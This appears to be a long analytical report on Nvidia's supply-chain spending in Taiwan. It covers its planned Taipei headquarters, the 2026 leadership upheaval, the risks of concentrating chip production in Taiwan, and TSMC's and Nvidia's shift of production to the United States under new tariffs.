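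Nvidia's purchases could also grow without Taiwan getting much of the increase, mainly because of memory but also because of production in the United States. ChannelLife reported that Nvidia plans to produce up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States with partners including TSMC, Foxconn, Wistron and Amkor. Huang's figure might still include payments to the Taiwanese partners for this work.

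Unless AI spending falls sharply, Nvidia will probably reach an annual pace of $150 billion during fiscal 2028 if the total includes everything that passes through Taiwanese supply chains. If the total excludes memory that Nvidia buys directly from foreign companies, it will more likely fall short that year.

### Eleven days without Huang

A plan that existed mainly in one executive's head should have faltered when that executive left. Huang resigned on 12 November after reports that he had had an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, according to NPR's *Nvidia's board of directors brings Jensen Huang back as CEO* (2026), and the company cited personal behaviour inconsistent with its code of conduct, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). On 17 November the board was still saying that it did not intend to bring him back. On 23 November Nvidia announced that the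 board had voted unanimously to reinstate him. (Libnanews dates the decision to the day before.)

Nvidia did not cut its buying plans in the meantime. On 17 November, with Kress in charge, the company raised its growth forecast for fiscal 2028 and announced new agreements with Kinsus and SPIL in Taiwan. Debora Shoquist, Nvidia's head of operations, called the supply chain "a strategic advantage" in the announcement. No supplier reported that Nvidia had cancelled or delayed an order.

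This is decent evidence that the purchases don't depend on Huang, but it covers a short period and only partly tests the claim. The $390 billion total dates from 25 October, before he left, and Nvidia must have negotiated most of the new agreements while he was in charge. The contracts also bind Nvidia whoever runs it. The higher growth forecast is better evidence, because Kress was free to leave it at 70%.

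A longer absence by Huang might have made more difference, because a successor would inherit Nvidia's written contracts but perhaps not its suppliers' goodwill. Huang personally negotiated agreements with major suppliers in Taiwan and South Korea, according to Tom's Hardware. SemiAnalysis believes that Nvidia's low memory prices rest partly on an informal arrangement with SK Group, the parent of SK Hynix.

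Kress also appears more cautious than Huang about supporting customers. She questioned how Nvidia chose which companies to help, and reportedly halved its initial commitment to the Ohio project before the two sides signed. Under her, Nvidia might have financed fewer customers, sold fewer systems and eventually needed less from Taiwan.

Huang has returned, but it is not completely settled who will run Nvidia. The independent directors are still investigating, and NPR reported that Huang was due to testify before congressional committees the following week. Nvidia is also looking for a chief compliance officer and has set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Stricter controls could reduce its sales abroad and therefore the orders it places, though its forecast already assumes no revenue from data center processors in China.

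## The Taipei headquarters

Nvidia's planned Taiwan headquarters, a campus it calls Constellation, should cost about $1.65 billion, or roughly four days of spending at $150 billion a year. Huang gave the $150 billion figure at the site, so it was easy to mistake for the cost of the campus. As of early December 2026, Nvidia hasn't started construction.

### What kind of headquarters

Nvidia is keeping its head office in Santa Clara, where Kress held a company-wide meeting on 18 November, according to DIGITIMES. UDN's *黃仁勳：輝達台灣總部2030年啟用 採玻璃帷幕透明設計* reports that Huang told staff in May that the Taipei building and a future building at the American headquarters would share a design and be built at the same time.

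Constellation will be a large base for research and engineering, though Taipei officials call it an "overseas headquarters". Nvidia's staff in Taiwan already design chips, write software and work on robotics, Huang said in UDN's *黃仁勳：輝達對台供應鏈年支出達1,500億美元 台灣員工將衝4000人*. He also wants them to do more joint engineering with suppliers, working out together how to make a product instead of sending over a finished design. For example, Nvidia's engineers might work with a contract manufacturer on cooling a new rack.

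In February, Huang said Nvidia was hiring engineers in Taiwan because its supply chain was growing rapidly, according to Focus Taiwan's *Nvidia to expand Taiwan presence amid supply chain growth* (2026).

Reuters wrote that the headquarters would bring Nvidia closer to TSMC. This applies to their working relationship more than to physical distance, because Nvidia already has offices in Neihu, another district of Taipei, and TSMC's head office is about an hour's drive away in Hsinchu. The main practical gain is space, which the Neihu offices were already short of in 2025, according to DIGITIMES.

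The headquarters will probably house some corporate work too. In October Nvidia advertised for its first director of government affairs in Taiwan, asking for at least 15 years' experience, according to 三立新聞網's *文組頂峰！輝達首徵台灣政府事務總監 「超狂15年資歷」條件曝引熱議* (2026).

Constellation will have room for about 4,000 people. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does NVIDIA have?* (2026) estimates that Nvidia had 47,771 employees in June, 55% of them in North America. A full campus would hold about 8% of Nvidia's estimated workforce.

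### How Nvidia got the land

Huang announced the location on 19 May 2025, before Nvidia had any right to build there. The city owned the two plots, T17 and T18, but Shin Kong Life, a Taiwanese insurer, held the surface rights, which let it build on the land and use it for a fixed period.

Nvidia first hoped to take over the lease held by the insurer Shin Kong Life. The talks stalled because each company insisted on its own terms, according to UDN. In October 2025 Shin Kong Life gave up its rights, and the city paid it back NT$4.4 billion (about $140 million).

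The city could then offer Nvidia the rights without an open tender. It based the price on an appraisal of the land and the cost of ending the earlier contract. Outsiders had guessed that Nvidia would pay between NT$9.7 billion and NT$10.9 billion, according to UDN's *輝達進駐北士科權利金拍板 地上權年限採「50加20」*. The final price was NT$12.2 billion (about $380 million), which includes about NT$1.27 billion of the settlement with Shin Kong Life.

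Excluding that part, Nvidia paid about NT$10.9 billion for the rights, at the top of the range people had estimated. It doesn't seem to have got the site cheaply, but nobody else could bid, so there is no way to know what another company would have paid.

Mayor Chiang Wan-an and Mark Steven Hoose, Nvidia's vice president for global tax, signed the lease on 11 February 2026. It runs for 50 years, and Nvidia can extend it by up to 20.

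Nvidia signed through a new Taipei subsidiary, 台灣輝達經典. According to UDN, Nvidia had considered using companies in Singapore, Hong Kong or the British Virgin Islands, and Chiang said he pressed it to set one up in Taipei instead. Nvidia gave the subsidiary NT$1 billion of capital and later added NT$3.3 billion, according to Taiwan Today's *Taipei, Nvidia ink deal for new headquarters* (2026). The economy ministry's investment commission approved the second sum for acquiring and developing the site.

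The two sums total NT$4.3 billion, about a third of the price of the land rights. In a November statement carried by UDN, the city said that the subsidiary had paid the price, the ground rent and a performance bond as the contract required, and that Huang's resignation didn't affect the lease. So either Nvidia has put in more money, perhaps as a loan, or the contract lets the subsidiary pay in instalments.

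### What the campus will cost

Nvidia's investment plan budgets more than NT$40 billion for construction, which TVBS News' *Nvidia picks Taipei for first overseas headquarters* (2026) converts to about $1.27 billion. The cost of the whole project would also include the land rights.

| Cost | Taiwan dollars | US dollars | Share of one year at $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface rights | NT$12.2 billion | $0.38 billion | 0.3% |
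| Construction | More than NT$40 billion | $1.27 billion | 0.8% |
| Total | More than NT$52.2 billion | $1.65 billion | 1.1% |

The construction figure may already include the land rights, since *輝達進駐北士科簽約 6月前開工* (何, 2026) also describes the NT$40 billion as "total investment". In that case the project would cost closer to $1.3 billion. But the estimate leaves out ground rent and possibly laboratory equipment and computers, and large buildings often go over budget.

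The campus accounts for very little of Huang's $150 billion a year. Its $1.65 billion cost, spread over the five years from 2026 to 2030, is $330 million a year, or about 0.2% of that figure. If the campus cost three times as much, its share would still be less than 1%.

Salaries would also be a small part of the $150 billion. Revelio Labs puts Nvidia's average salary worldwide at about $162,000. At that rate, 4,000 employees would cost about $650 million a year, and engineers in Taiwan probably earn less.

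The building is expensive for an office building. 魏 gives its planned size as about 700,000 square feet in *〈輝達員工大會〉台灣新總部2030年啟用 將容納4,000名員工*, so construction would cost around $1,800 per square foot. The large underground car park explains some of the cost, especially if the 700,000 square feet excludes it.

UDN's *輝達海外總部落腳北士科 北市府簽122億地上權合約* gives the investment in the campus as more than 40 billion US dollars, but the city's figure was in Taiwan dollars. The error makes the cost more than 30 times too high.

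The city promised 10,000 jobs, but the building is for 4,000 people. *Taipei signs NT$12.2 billion Nvidia deal; groundbreaking set for June* (Chen and Lee, 2026) attributes the jobs to the campus's operations. However, Chinese-language reports quote the mayor as saying that they would come "from construction through to operation", so the total probably includes builders, and perhaps people at other companies.

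### Construction has not started

Nvidia held a staff meeting on the empty headquarters site on 27 May. Huang told the mayor there, "I can't wait to break ground", according to FTV News' *輝達北士科總部設計曝光! 將在台投資1500億美元* (2026). *Jensen Huang pledges $150 billion a year in Taiwan* (Cabili, 2026) ran under a headline saying that Nvidia "breaks ground" on the headquarters, but the article itself said Nvidia planned to do so later in the year.

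The start date has slipped twice. In February the city hoped for a start in June or July 2026, and in May Huang said it would be at the end of 2026.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11 February 2026 | Nvidia's subsidiary and the city sign the lease |
| 27 May | Huang says work will start at the end of 2026 and the campus will open in 2030 |
| 15 July | Nvidia applies for a building permit |
| 5 November | A preliminary panel passes the plan for the underground walls |
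| 3 December | The city's design committee passes the same plan, with amendments |
| 2027 | Officials expect work on the walls to start |
| 2030 | Planned opening |

The committee's decision covers only the underground walls. To make them, builders dig a deep, narrow trench around the edge of the site and fill it with reinforced concrete. The finished walls hold back soil and groundwater while the builders dig out the basement.

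Nvidia must answer the committee's questions before it can get a permit for the wall works. The committee will review the buildings, floor plans and landscaping separately. City officials told UDN that Nvidia could keep designing the buildings while work on the walls began, so the second review need not delay the walls.

Opening in 2030 still looks possible, particularly late in the year. But if work starts in mid-2027, Nvidia will have at most three and a half years to dig a large basement, put up an unusual building and fit it out, which leaves little room for another delay.

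### Soft soil and 2,000 parking spaces

A committee member described the soil under the site as extremely soft and asked for more detail on the structure of the walls. Taipower has the same problem at its planned substation site in the park. According to UDN, a fully underground substation there would have needed a 25-meter-deep excavation and walls 45 or 46 meters deep, because the ground beside the Keelung River is weak and the water table is high.

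Nvidia's building will be hexagonal above ground. To fit its columns, the designers have set the underground structure at an angle to the walls that cross the site. The committee accepted this on condition that the designers supply more documents.

Parking took up more of the discussion. Nvidia wants 2,000 spaces, more than six times the 318 the rules require, and the city's transport department asked it to explain why. Nvidia's representatives replied that most staff at technology companies in Neihu drive to work. They also said many people at the new site would work hours that suited meetings with colleagues abroad, so they would travel outside the rush hour.

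The second argument is reasonable, but it addresses traffic only if staff do arrive at odd hours. The 2,000 parking spaces would let half of the 4,000 employees drive. Nvidia also plans to run a shuttle bus from Zhishan, the nearest metro station, at least every five minutes. Committee members asked for a cycle lane and three rows of trees.

(Huang had told staff in May that he disliked how much land Silicon Valley companies give over to cars, which is why the parking will be under the building. He also said that the first thing Nvidia put into the design was a bar.)

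The committee postponed the decision on the number of parking spaces until the review of the buildings. Liu Mei-hsiu, the vice chair who ran the meeting, noted that Wistron had increased its parking in Neihu fourfold over the original number and also ran shuttles, so Nvidia isn't the first company to want many extra spaces. If the city later cuts the number, Nvidia may have to redesign a basement whose outer walls are already under construction.

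### How many people work for Nvidia in Taiwan

Nvidia most likely has a little over 2,000 employees in Taiwan. Digital Today reports 1,100 in 2024, 1,800 in 2025 and more than 2,000 in 2026. This agrees with the Taipei Times count and with Huang's comments about hiring.

The count of about 1,000 is less likely to be a reporting error because several outlets attribute it to Huang. But it matches the size of Nvidia's staff in 2024, so he may have given an old figure, or reporters may have confused the headcount with the size of the crowd.

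UDN's *輝達北士科新總部 2030啟用* started from 1,000 employees and concluded that Nvidia would recruit another 3,000 people in Taiwan. From a base of just over 2,000, however, Nvidia needs fewer than 2,000 more to fill the building. It could hire them by growing about 19% a year until 2030, close to the 20% growth Revelio Labs estimates for the whole company this year.

Nvidia's intention to fill the building is also not contractually binding. At a dinner with Quanta managers, Huang said that if Nvidia had a building for 4,000 people, it ought to fill it with 4,000 amazing ones.

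### The 240 megawatts

Taipower explained at a briefing on 28 May that a planned substation, Wenlin, could supply 240 megawatts (MW) to the whole technology park. Several reports, including *Nvidia's Taipei hub pushes power demand to 240MW* (Liu, 2026), connect that figure with the headquarters, but it isn't Nvidia's demand.

In 2021 Taipower expected the park to need 120 MW by 2034. It revised the forecast after Huang chose the site, and now thinks demand could pass 200 MW as Nvidia attracts other companies. Chip firms in particular use a lot of electricity. The city also wants room for 170 electric buses at the park's bus depot, and charging them could take more than 30 MW.

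Reports of the briefing differ on how much power Nvidia has requested. UDN wrote that Nvidia had applied for 56 MW. The Liberty Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, wrote that applications from everyone in the park, including Nvidia, totaled more than 56 MW.

The Liberty Times version is more believable. If Nvidia wanted all 56 MW for 4,000 staff, that would be 14 kilowatts per person, many times what an office needs. The newspaper had also reported earlier that the headquarters would use far less power than a large data center (Liberty Times). Taipower plans to supply both Nvidia and other users from a temporary 60 MW substation, so if Nvidia took 56 MW, only 4 MW would be left for the others. Nvidia might still want a lot of power if it puts large test systems in the building.

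Taipower plans to supply the park in three stages.

| Stage | Capacity | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Existing substations nearby | 54 MW | Upgrades due to finish in 2027 |
| Temporary substation | 60 MW | Within 20 months of a construction permit |
| Permanent Wenlin substation | 240 MW | 72 to 84 months after a building permit |

Even if Taipower got a building permit on 1 January 2027, it wouldn't finish the permanent substation until 2033 or 2034, well after Nvidia plans to move in, so the temporary substation matters more for the move. To have it running by January 2030, Taipower needs to start building by about May 2028. If its 60 MW is added to the 54 MW from nearby substations, the park will have 114 MW, about twice what companies had applied for by May. Nvidia's offices should have enough power, and a shortage would more likely hold back the companies that want to move in around them.

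### Who gets the credit

Chiang was running for another term as mayor in Taiwan's November 2026 local elections. He belongs to the Kuomintang, the main opposition party nationally, while the Democratic Progressive Party (DPP) runs the national government and therefore controls Taipower. Both parties had good reason to claim credit for Nvidia's headquarters.

According to FTV News' *Taipei and Nvidia sign contract for Taiwan headquarters* (2026), Chiang said at the signing in February that the deal was largely thanks to his efforts, though he also thanked the national cabinet for its help. On 3 November, a few weeks before the vote, Premier Cho Jung-tai said the national government had given Nvidia timely support through its budget, laws and policies. Chuang's *Nvidia selects Taipei tech park for overseas headquarters* (2026) reported Cho's remarks and called the project a key achievement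 for Chiang.

The city did more than the national government to secure the land for Nvidia. It owned the plots, bought out Shin Kong Life and negotiated the lease. The national government's part was also necessary. It approved the subsidiary's capital and confirmed a tax refund that reduced the cost of the settlement by about NT$160 million.

They also argued over who had delayed the substation. Taipower asked the city for land on 26 May 2025, a week after Huang's announcement, and wanted to build above ground, which would take about five years. The city wanted the substation underground, which would take about nine. On the morning of Huang's staff event a year later, Puma Shen, the DPP's candidate for mayor, accused the city of holding up Taipower's plan for more than a year. By that evening the city and Taipower had agreed to put the transformers one floor below ground and the rest above,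 the Liberty Times reported. Building it that way should take six to seven years.

Shen's complaint is fair about the timing, since a year of talks ended within hours of a public attack, while Huang was in town. But the city's objection had a basis. Its 2009 plan for the park says the substation should in principle be underground, and city officials said that none of the substations Taipei was building or planning was above ground. Taipower also had sound engineering reasons to avoid digging deep beside a river. Its chairman, Tseng Wen-sheng, apologized to the head of the neighborhood the next day because nobody had told her that a substation was coming.

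## Dependence on Taiwan and production in the United States

Nvidia can't quickly move its chip manufacturing out of Taiwan, although it could put its offices in almost any city. The Next Web treated Huang's remarks as an admission of dependence on Taiwan. The company does depend on Taiwan, but its spending there is a poor measure of how much.

A better measure of dependence is how long Nvidia would need to replace a lost supplier and how much that would cost. If memory prices double, Nvidia may pay billions more to Taiwanese companies that resell memory, but those companies become no harder to replace. Nvidia pays KYEC fairly little, yet KYEC does nearly all of Nvidia's chip testing, and Nvidia would struggle to ship its products without it.

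The replacement times below are rough estimates, based on how long recent projects have taken or should take. A fab is a chip factory.

| What Nvidia would lose | Recent evidence | Time to replace most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge chips from TSMC | TSMC broke ground on its first Arizona fab in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024 | Three years or more |
| Advanced packaging | SPIL's new lines for Nvidia are due two and a half years after the agreement | Two to three years |
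| Chip testing | KYEC's American plant should reach high volume six months after the agreement | Six months to a year |
| Board and rack assembly | In April 2025 Nvidia expected new Texas plants to reach mass production in 12 to 15 months | About a year, or less where plants already exist |

The cost is harder to estimate. TSMC says its overseas fabs currently lower its gross margin by about 2 percentage points and will later lower it by 3 to 4, NOWnews今日新聞 reported. Those fabs make only a small part of TSMC's chips, so their own margin must be much lower than that of the Taiwanese fabs. If they brought in a tenth of TSMC's revenue, for example, the gap would have to be about 20 points to lower the overall margin by 2. Nvidia keeps about three-quarters of its revenue as gross profit, so it could afford to pay more for chips made elsewhere, but the time needed to move production is a bigger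 problem.

### The case that the concentration is dangerous

The argument has three premises:

1. Most of Nvidia's production runs through Taiwan.
2. No other place could match Taiwan's output within a few years.
3. Something could plausibly interrupt production there.

If all three are true, a single event could cut off most of the world's supply of new AI chips.

TSMC makes more than 90% of the world's leading-edge chips, according to Mint's *‘No more wafers’*. It makes nearly all of its newest, 2-nanometer chips in Taiwan. The main processor dies in Nvidia's Rubin systems are made with a 3-nanometer process, which TSMC runs in Tainan, in southern Taiwan. TSMC's only working fab in Arizona uses an older process that suits Blackwell, Nvidia's previous generation.

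Even chips made in Arizona mostly depend on Taiwan. TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia, so Nvidia and Apple still send many of the chips they buy in Arizona to Taiwan for packaging, according to 정's *TSMC “美애리조나에 패키징 공장…2029년 이전 구축”*.

Some of the work happens outside Taiwan. South Korea makes most of the memory, Ibiden makes substrates in Japan, and Amkor does some packaging. This lowers Taiwan's share of Nvidia's spending much more than it lowers Nvidia's dependence on Taiwan, because a Rubin system can't work without the processors made there.

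### Could anyone else make the chips?

Besides TSMC, only Samsung and Intel make chips at the leading edge. Each foundry has its own design rules, so to move a chip to either company, engineers would have to redesign much of it, test samples and then wait for enough factory space. This would probably take a couple of years even if the space existed, and neither company has anything like TSMC's capacity for such chips.

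Moving production to another TSMC fab is easier but still slow. TSMC finished the building for its second Arizona fab in 2025 and plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2027, according to Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026). That leaves about two years to install machines and get them to produce good chips reliably. Customers also have to qualify their designs on the new line, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

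TSMC also has no spare capacity. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported in September that the company was short of 3-nanometer, 2-nanometer and packaging capacity, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of it. On 4 December TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told customers at a ceremony in Arizona that he had no more wafers to share. He was joking, but AMD's Lisa Su asked for more in her own speech a few minutes later.

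Packaging might be easier to replace, since Intel has a rival method called EMIB and the shortage at TSMC gives Intel a chance to win customers. But the largest packages are difficult to make. Wei said in October that TSMC was already mass-producing packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area a chip-printing machine can expose at once. He thought no other company could do this yet, according to 华尔街见闻's *台积电法说会* (2026). Wei has an interest in saying so, though TSMC's full order book suggests customers agree.

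TSMC's building plans won't end the concentration of chip production in Taiwan soon. The company has 13 chip and packaging plants under way there and five or six abroad, Observer reported. The 13 include an additional 3-nanometer fab in Tainan, due to start volume production in the first half of 2028. In 2025, when TSMC planned to spend $165 billion in Arizona, it expected the finished site to have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips. It has since added $100 billion to the plan, so Arizona's share may eventually be higher, but probably not before the 2030s.

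Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, is more optimistic. He said at the same ceremony that America had made less than 2% of the cutting-edge chips it uses, and that this would rise to 40% and then 50%. These are shares of American demand, not world output, and Mint's report of his remarks gives no date for either target. For at least the next two years, nobody could replace most of what TSMC makes in Taiwan.

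### What could interrupt production

Earthquakes are the most frequent threat, and TSMC has handled recent ones well. A magnitude 7.2 earthquake hit eastern Taiwan in April 2024, the strongest in 25 years. TSMC had more than 70% of its fab machines running again within ten hours and put its losses at about NT$3 billion (under $100 million). A smaller earthquake in January 2025, closer to Tainan, cost TSMC about NT$5.3 billion. Each loss was less than 1% of a quarter's revenue.

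A major earthquake directly under Tainan, where TSMC makes the 3-nanometer chips that Rubin needs, could be much worse. Repairs might take months if the shaking damaged the machines that print circuits, since only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced type. But TSMC's fabs are spread across several Taiwanese cities, so an earthquake would be unlikely to stop them all for long.

Loss of imported gas could affect every fab in Taiwan at once. The island's power stations rely heavily on gas, and its storage tanks hold only about 11 days' supply. Typhoons can delay tankers, and a crisis in the Middle East can cut off supplies from Qatar. Taiwan would still have some power after the gas ran out because it has larger stocks of coal, and the government could cut power to other users to keep the fabs running. A shortage of a few weeks would hurt many other companies before it stopped TSMC.

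A blockade could keep gas out for much longer. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and its forces have practiced surrounding the island in several large exercises since 2022. Finished processors are light and leave by air, so a blockade at sea might not stop any of these shipments at first. But it would stop gas tankers and many of the chemicals that fabs need. In 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, ran war games on a blockade in which gas was the first fuel to run out.

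China could also take a milder step, such as having its coast guard inspect ships bound for Taiwan and calling the inspections customs enforcement. Shipping companies and insurers might then stay away without anyone firing a shot. China could let ships serving the chip industry through if it wanted to avoid angering other countries.

War would almost certainly stop production, because chip factories need steady power, very pure chemicals, and regular help from foreign equipment makers. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader would find the factories inoperable. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over Taiwan would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output, with the loss of chips among the main causes.

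No one knows how likely a blockade or war is in a given year. American officials have said that Xi Jinping told China's military to be ready to invade by 2027, but that doesn't mean he has decided to attack. Even a small annual risk matters, because a 1% chance each year becomes nearly 10% over a decade, which is about how long TSMC's American fabs will take to finish.

Nvidia has little finished stock to cover an interruption. Finished products were 22% of its inventory in July 2026, or about $7 billion, which covers less than four weeks of sales. Most of the rest was memory and half-finished goods that need TSMC or other Taiwanese companies to complete them. A leading-edge wafer takes about three months to make, so a power failure that ruins wafers in progress reduces deliveries to customers months later.

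All three premises hold up, though "single point of failure" is slightly misleading because the industry has several. ASML is one, and SK Hynix in South Korea comes close. Taiwan is the most worrying because several of the steps that are hardest to replace happen there and China claims the island. A disruption there would also hurt AMD, Google and Amazon, which get their AI chips from TSMC too. Chinese companies that make their own chips would be less affected.

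Data centers that already have their chips would keep running, so an interruption would mostly stop the world's computing power from growing. It would still be extremely expensive for Nvidia, which expects to sell $130 billion of products in the current quarter.

### Does dependence protect Taiwan?

Many people in Taiwan see the concentration as a source of safety. They call it the "silicon shield", a phrase the journalist Craig Addison popularized in a 2001 book. Attacking Taiwan would wreck an industry that China's own economy needs, and the United States would have a strong reason to defend the island. President Lai Ching-te's government has been making the second point in Washington, presenting Taiwan's role in the AI boom as a strategic asset, according to The Next Web. On this view, Huang's $150 billion is good for Taiwan because it shows how much America's most valuable chip company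 could lose in an attack.

Taiwan's chips plausibly make an attack more damaging for China, which buys huge numbers of them for phones, cars and other electronics. But this argument has several weaknesses.

China's claim to Taiwan is much older than TSMC, and China's leaders might accept a severe economic loss to achieve a political goal, as governments have done in many past wars.

AI chips may not deter China much. If production in Taiwan stopped, the United States would lose its main source of advanced AI chips, but American export controls already keep China from buying most of the best ones. A Chinese government that thought it was falling behind in AI might even see a stoppage as an advantage.

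Some people have also argued that the fabs make Taiwan more attractive to seize. In 2022 Chen Wenling, an economist at a Chinese government-backed think tank, said China should seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. A year earlier, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris had suggested in an American military journal that Taiwan should threaten to destroy the fabs if China invaded. The threat would be hard to believe, since carrying it out would wreck Taiwan's own economy, and it may be unnecessary if Liu was right that the fabs couldn't run under occupation.

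The more the United States depends on Taiwan, the more reason it has both to defend the island and to move production home. Lutnick has openly preferred moving production, and argued in 2025 that having nearly all of the chips made in Taiwan makes the island harder to protect. Taiwan's government refused his proposal to split production evenly between the two countries. If the United States eventually makes half of its own chips, it will have less at stake in Taiwan, but it would still lose the other half in a war.

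The shield also does nothing about earthquakes, and little about the milder kind of blockade in which China lets chip shipments through.

People who worry about the concentration and people who welcome it can both be right, because the first group focuses mainly on how much damage an interruption would do and the second on how likely one is. If there were a 2% chance each year of an interruption that cost the world $5 trillion, the expected loss would be $100 billion a year. If fabs elsewhere reduced the damage to $3 trillion, the expected loss would fall to $60 billion. The weaker shield would cancel out that gain only if it raised the annual chance of an interruption to about 3.3%.

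These numbers are invented, but it seems unlikely that a few American fabs would raise the risk of war by two-thirds, particularly while TSMC is building twice as many plants in Taiwan as abroad. Taiwan might reasonably see this differently, since it would lose far more than chips in a war, and even a small increase in the risk matters more to Taiwan than to the United States.

### What is moving to the United States

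TSMC plans to spend $265 billion in Arizona, up from $12 billion when it announced the project in 2020. The latest increase, $100 billion in July 2026, brought the plan to 12 chip and packaging plants, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

At the December ceremony President Donald Trump gave the total as $365 billion, but TSMC told Reuters that it was still $265 billion, GeekRadar reported. Mint also described the $100 billion as if TSMC had just announced it. TSMC's spending is capital expenditure, unlike most of Nvidia's spending in Taiwan, because TSMC will own the plants.

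| Arizona plant | Process | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First fab | 4-nanometer | In volume production since late 2024 |
| Second fab | 3-nanometer | TSMC is installing machines; volume production planned for the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third fab | 2-nanometer and A16, its successor | Machines due from September 2027; volume production by the end of the decade |
| Fourth fab | 2-nanometer family | Early construction |
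| Fifth fab | Not announced | TSMC broke ground on 4 December; no production date |
| First packaging plant | CoWoS and 3D stacking | Early construction; TSMC aims to open it before 2029 |

*TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) is the source of the dates for installing machines, and it also reports that the first fab now contributes to TSMC's profits. TSMC says that fab's yield, the share of chips that work, is similar to yields in Taiwan. This matters because many people doubted that TSMC could run an American fab well.

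Nvidia has to share the fab's output with Apple, which expects to get more than 100 million chips from it in 2026, and AMD, which says it has shipped millions of server processors made there. UDN's *台積電亞利桑那廠12/4辦擴建典禮 2奈米考慮落腳德州* reports that TSMC has applied for a tax break on a possible $22.6 billion fab in Texas but says it is still evaluating the idea.

Packaging is further behind. UDN reported that Amkor expects to finish a plant in Arizona in mid-2027 and start production in early 2028, before TSMC's own packaging plant opens. SPIL also plans a packaging plant there.

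GlobalFoundries will make interposers for TSMC in New York from the first half of 2028 under a five-year, $2 billion deal, according to Tom's Hardware's *GlobalFoundries to produce silicon interposers for TSMC's CoWoS in the US*. The deal doesn't cover attaching the chips, mounting the package on its substrate or testing it. The interposers are for a version of CoWoS that Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin processors don't use, so the deal would help Nvidia mainly by freeing some of TSMC's own capacity.

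If these dates hold, Nvidia could have 3-nanometer processors made and packaged in the United States during 2028. But Nvidia releases a new platform about once a year, so by then its newest chips may need a process that TSMC still runs only in Taiwan. In that case, Arizona would be a good backup only for older products.

Assembly has moved much faster. Nvidia announced in April 2025 that Foxconn and Wistron would build AI supercomputers in Texas, according to Invezz's *Nvidia avslöjar planer för USA-tillverkade AI-superdatorer mitt i $500 miljarder utbyggnad* (2025). Wistron now has a working factory in Fort Worth, with more than 500 jobs. In Houston, Foxconn will produce shipping containers with Vera Rubin computers, power and cooling already installed. Customers should be able to get them running in as little as 14 days on a prepared site, and the first should be available in early 2027,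 according to the Liberty Times' *輝達攜台積電、鴻海、緯創擴大美國AI製造 資料中心投資估支撐逾30萬個製造業工作機會* (2026).

These factories make Nvidia less dependent on Taiwan for assembly, which was the easiest step to replace. They do little to reduce its dependence on Taiwan for chips, most of which still come from there.

Nvidia is also helping to pay for American factories that make other parts. It has a $2 billion partnership with Coherent, whose expanded plant in Sherman, Texas, will produce material for the lasers that carry data between chips, according to WSOC-TV's *Nvidia's Huang pledges AI will boost manufacturing jobs*.

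### Tariffs and the trade deal with Taiwan

The American government is using subsidies and the threat of tariffs to attract chipmakers. The Biden administration awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). The grants are only about 2.5% of what TSMC now plans to spend, and the Trump administration has relied more on tariffs.

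In January 2026 the United States put a 25% tariff on some advanced chips under Section 232, a law that allows tariffs on national security grounds. But the tariff exempts chips for American data centers, where most of Nvidia's products go. Hsiao (2026), in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*, calculated that the United States imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and collected the tariff on hardly any of them. A 25% tariff on all of them would have come to about $36 billion.

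The exemption may not last. The Commerce Department was supposed to report on it by 1 July but had published nothing by late August, according to *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch* (Stan, 2026). Stan cites an analysis from the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which estimates that ending the exemption would cost $90 billion a year and 243,000 jobs. The association represents technology companies, so its estimate may well be too high.

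Lutnick has said that the United States wants a broad chip tariff that exempts companies committed to manufacturing there, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*. The administration had not announced one by 26 November, when The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it is confident of keeping previously agreed tariffs with US* appeared. Separate tariffs that the administration proposed that week exempt chips and servers, according to Mint's *Chips and iPhones are safe from new tariffs. Here’s what isn’t*.

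Taiwan has already negotiated better terms for its companies. Under a deal signed in January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in the United States, and Taiwan is to guarantee at least another $250 billion in credit, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership*. In return, the United States capped its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and promised chipmakers duty-free quotas. In February, the two sides signed a wider trade agreement, which still needed approval from Taiwan's legislature at the time, according to Global Taiwan Institute's *What's In the New US-Taiwan "Agreement on Reciprocal Trade"?* (2026).

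The quotas depend on how much a company builds in America. Suppose TSMC is building fabs that can make 100,000 wafers a year. During construction it may import 2.5 times that capacity, the equivalent of 250,000 wafers, without paying the chip tariff. Once the fabs are finished, the limit falls to 1.5 times, or 150,000. TSMC therefore has a reason to keep starting new fabs. Taiwan's cabinet says the tariff on chips above the quota will be at most 15%, according to UDN's *半導體業闖過頭關 備戰232條款*.

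The deal allows for Taiwan to keep making most of the chips for some time. Even after a company finishes its fabs, it would import 60% of its duty-free supply and make 40% in America if it used its full quota. It is also unclear how customs officials would apply the quotas to Nvidia's processors, since most of them arrive inside servers that other companies import.

### Nvidia's $500 billion of American production

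On 1 December 2026, Nvidia repeated its target of making up to $500 billion worth of computing systems in the United States with its partners. It gave no deadline this time, but when it first announced the figure in April 2025, the target was for the next four years. According to Barchart's *‘I Was Probably the First CEO to Jump Behind That’*, Huang has also described the target as half a trillion dollars of AI supercomputers built "in this administration", which ends in January 2029.

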